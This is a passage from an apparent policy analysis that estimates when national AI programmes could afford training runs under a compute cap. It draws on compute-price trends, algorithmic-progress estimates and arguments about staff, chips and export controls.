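| One team gets the whole of the largest cluster | All eight | All except Saudi Arabia, whose cluster size is unknown | None |

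As in the hypothetical programme earlier, the share of the machine given to one team matters most. Five more programmes could train at 10^25 FLOP if they gave one team sole use of their largest machine for up to 90 days.

Price matters least. The verdicts stay the same whether we use the low of October 2025 or the advertised price of November 2026, although at $3.92 India would have only 2% of its budget to spare.

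Low utilisation is a real risk, since the Korean and Swiss teams reached only about half the standard speed once lost time is included. At 20% utilisation, nobody could finish a 10^25 run in 90 days with the share of computing capacity that teams have had so far. A state could compensate by letting the run take longer. It would take 106 days on all of Isambard-AI, about 94 on all of Japan's ABCI 3.0, and 141 on Sarvam's 4,096 chips, which still fits within Sarvam's six-month award.

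The multiplier could easily be higher than four. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed on the stock market. Epoch AI points out that both companies used much more compute on experiments than on final runs, even though they could study the leaders' published methods. A state that copies a proven design should therefore not count on saving most of the compute used for experiments. India is the most exposed, because a 10^25 run is out of its reach if the multiplier rises above 5.3.

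None of these changes brings a 10^26 run within reach. Such a run needs four months on JUPITER. Even if the EU gave one team that time, the run would fail the money test on paper, although the EU and Germany have already paid for the machine.

### How long until the price falls to the budget

If a state can't afford a run now, it can wait for computing to get cheaper. The wait depends on the size of the gap and how quickly it closes:

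years = ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the yearly fall is a factor, so 2 means that the cost halves each year. For a budget of $20 million and a final run at 10^26:

1. The run costs $208 million, or 10.4 times the budget, and ln(10.4) is 2.34.
2. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on new AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, and ln(1.49) is 0.40.
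3. Dividing 2.34 by 0.40 gives about 5.9 years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other price paths. "A rise like 2026's" means 38%, the increase in one-year H100 contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026.

| Price path | Final run ($208 million) | Whole programme ($833 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 49% more compute per dollar each year | 5.9 years | 9.4 years |
| The same, at the ends of Epoch AI's range (66% and 36%) | 4.6 to 7.6 years | 7.4 to 12.1 years |
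| 30% more each year, an older estimate | 8.9 years | 14.2 years |
| Flat prices | Never | Never |
| One more year with a rise like 2026's, then 49% | 7.7 years | 11.2 years |
| A rise like 2026's every year | Never, and the gap widens | Never, and the gap widens |

The older estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer record, covering Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, and gives a figure closer to the new estimate. It reports that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and launch prices every 5.03 years. Together these imply about 42% more speed per dollar each year, which would make the wait for the final run 6.8 years.

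Epoch AI's 49% is probably too optimistic for large training runs. Its measure counts speed in very short number formats, so the GB300 scores about a third better per dollar than the GB200, although the two have about the same 16-bit speed. The measure also uses peak speeds, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that chip memory speed doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If chips spend more of their time waiting for data, utilisation falls and some of the gain is lost.

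Performance per dollar also improves unevenly. It rose by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A state that plans around the average rate could wait 18 months and see almost no change.

Rents do not have to follow chip prices, as the rise in rents in 2026 showed. A state that buys chips therefore benefits more directly from the long-run trend in chip prices than one that rents them.

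A larger budget also shortens the wait. On the 49% trend, raising the budget by 49% saves exactly one year. The same formula shows when actual yearly budgets would cover a whole programme, if they keep pace with inflation and governments renew them.

| Programme | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 5.1 years | 10.8 years |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 years | 8.6 years |
| European Union | 1.5 years | 7.3 years |
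| UAE | Now | 4.9 years |
| Japan | Now | 3.0 years |
| South Korea | Now | 2.2 years |
| Saudi Arabia | Now | Now, if HUMAIN raises the money it plans to spend |

South Korea's figure for 10^27 FLOP is the most doubtful, because its 4.7 trillion won may be one-time funding. Switzerland is not included because the computing hours it can give to a run will not increase until it replaces its Alps supercomputer.

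### Better algorithms do not make FLOP cheaper

A cap limits the number of operations in a training run, and better training methods don't change the price of an operation. They make a run of 10^26 FLOP produce a more capable model, but the run costs the same. The timing formula therefore leaves out what people usually call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI defines this as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, and notes that better data contributes to it as well as better algorithms.

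Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known early estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). From models of 2012 to 2023, they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year. A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked it out as follows:

1. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability.
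2. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the methods and data were the same, so extra compute explained the differences in capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7).
3. They found that leading models gained a further 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain.
4. Compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, to produce the same gain.

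The result depends heavily on the second step. The yearly gain is fourfold with the Llama 2 family alone and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, which covers both central estimates.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less compute later developers need each year to match an existing model, which is closer to a middle power's position. It finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction for 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. That range is probably too high as a general rule, because models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a lot of compute for what they could do, so they were easy to match with less.

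Nesov's guess about one company's recent models is closer to the older estimate. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov suggests that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 about threefold, from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26.

| Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Time until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run of today |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years |
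| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The state with $20 million would wait 5.9 years to buy 10^26 FLOP. But if methods improved sixfold a year and chips by 49%, after 1.1 years it could train a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 FLOP. If methods improved at that rate but chip prices stayed flat, it would need 1.3 years.

These figures assume that the state learns new methods as soon as the leading companies do, but those companies keep many of their methods secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

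Progress would probably continue under a cap, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier has improved by 0.55 units a year, and that better methods account for about 0.3 of that. If a cap froze the size of training runs and methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would rise a little over half as fast as before. Much of the research on methods needs only small runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that nine of the 36 innovations it examined used negligible compute.

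Some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a technique that improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A state training at 10^24 might therefore gain less each year than the estimates above suggest. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

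Better algorithms can also reduce the cost of a capped run indirectly, because regulators may respond by lowering the cap. Anthropic used to describe 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10^25. McCandlish argues that the higher threshold can miss capable models. This threshold triggers oversight rather than a ban, but the same reasoning applies to a treaty. Lowering a cap tenfold would cut the price of a capped run by as much as almost six years of progress in chips would.

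### Is frontier training out of reach?

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey argue that nearly every state should give up on training frontier models. They cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. To keep up, a state would have to spend billions of dollars and multiply that spending every year. They accept that any given capability soon becomes cheap, but argue that by then a determined state can only build last year's model.

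This argument is strong while runs can keep growing, but a cap would remove its main premise. The next table starts with a 10^26 run that costs $208 million. It compares the growth rates they cite with a cap that holds runs at that size while chips improve by 49% a year.

| Years from now | Leading run grows 3.5-fold a year | Leading run grows 2.4-fold a year | Largest legal run under a 10^26 cap |
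|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $729 million | $500 million | $140 million |
| 2 | $2.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $94 million |
| 3 | $8.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $63 million |

A state that could just afford the leading training run today would need 14 to 43 times as much money to afford the leading run in three years without a cap, but less than a third of today's amount with one.

Woodward and Rogoyski also list what they think a state without frontier capability can afford. Adapting an open model would cost it single-digit millions of dollars, and building its own infrastructure to run models would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions. A whole training programme costs about $8 million at 10^24 and $83 million at 10^25, so a cap at either level would bring training from scratch into the price range they consider affordable. At 10^26, a programme would still cost more than anything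 on their list. They could still object that spending the money on running and testing existing models would improve security more.

**Skilled staff.** Even under a cap, a new team would lack the experience of a leading laboratory, which Woodward and Rogoyski say money alone cannot buy. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) likewise treats the supply of skilled workers as a limit that a state can raise only slowly and at high cost, though it can also recruit abroad. Recruiting may be getting easier, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A cap would also give teams time to catch up, because the runs they had to master would stop growing.

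**Chip supply.** A cap would lower the number of chips a state needs, but the state would still have to get them from a few foreign companies. Power and cooling can also take years to build, and Clancy and Naugle point out that a state with plenty of chips may lack the electricity or water to use them. If export rules shut a state out of the best chips, it needs larger clusters. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best chips restricted by American export controls were 23.6 times as fast as the best uncontrolled ones, and that proposed changes would cut that ratio to 3.54. Even then, a state limited to uncontrolled chips would need about three and a half times as many for the same run.

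After an order led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026, Washington restored access for some trusted partners before most foreign users. A state with its own finished model could keep using it, but would be vulnerable to foreign legal control during the 90-day training run, especially if it rented chips from an American company.

That vulnerability could also change how much compute governments are willing to give one team. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The mere possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal in a crisis led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A government with the same worry about AI might reserve its whole national machine for one model, which would be enough for most of the eight programmes to complete a 10^25 FLOP run.
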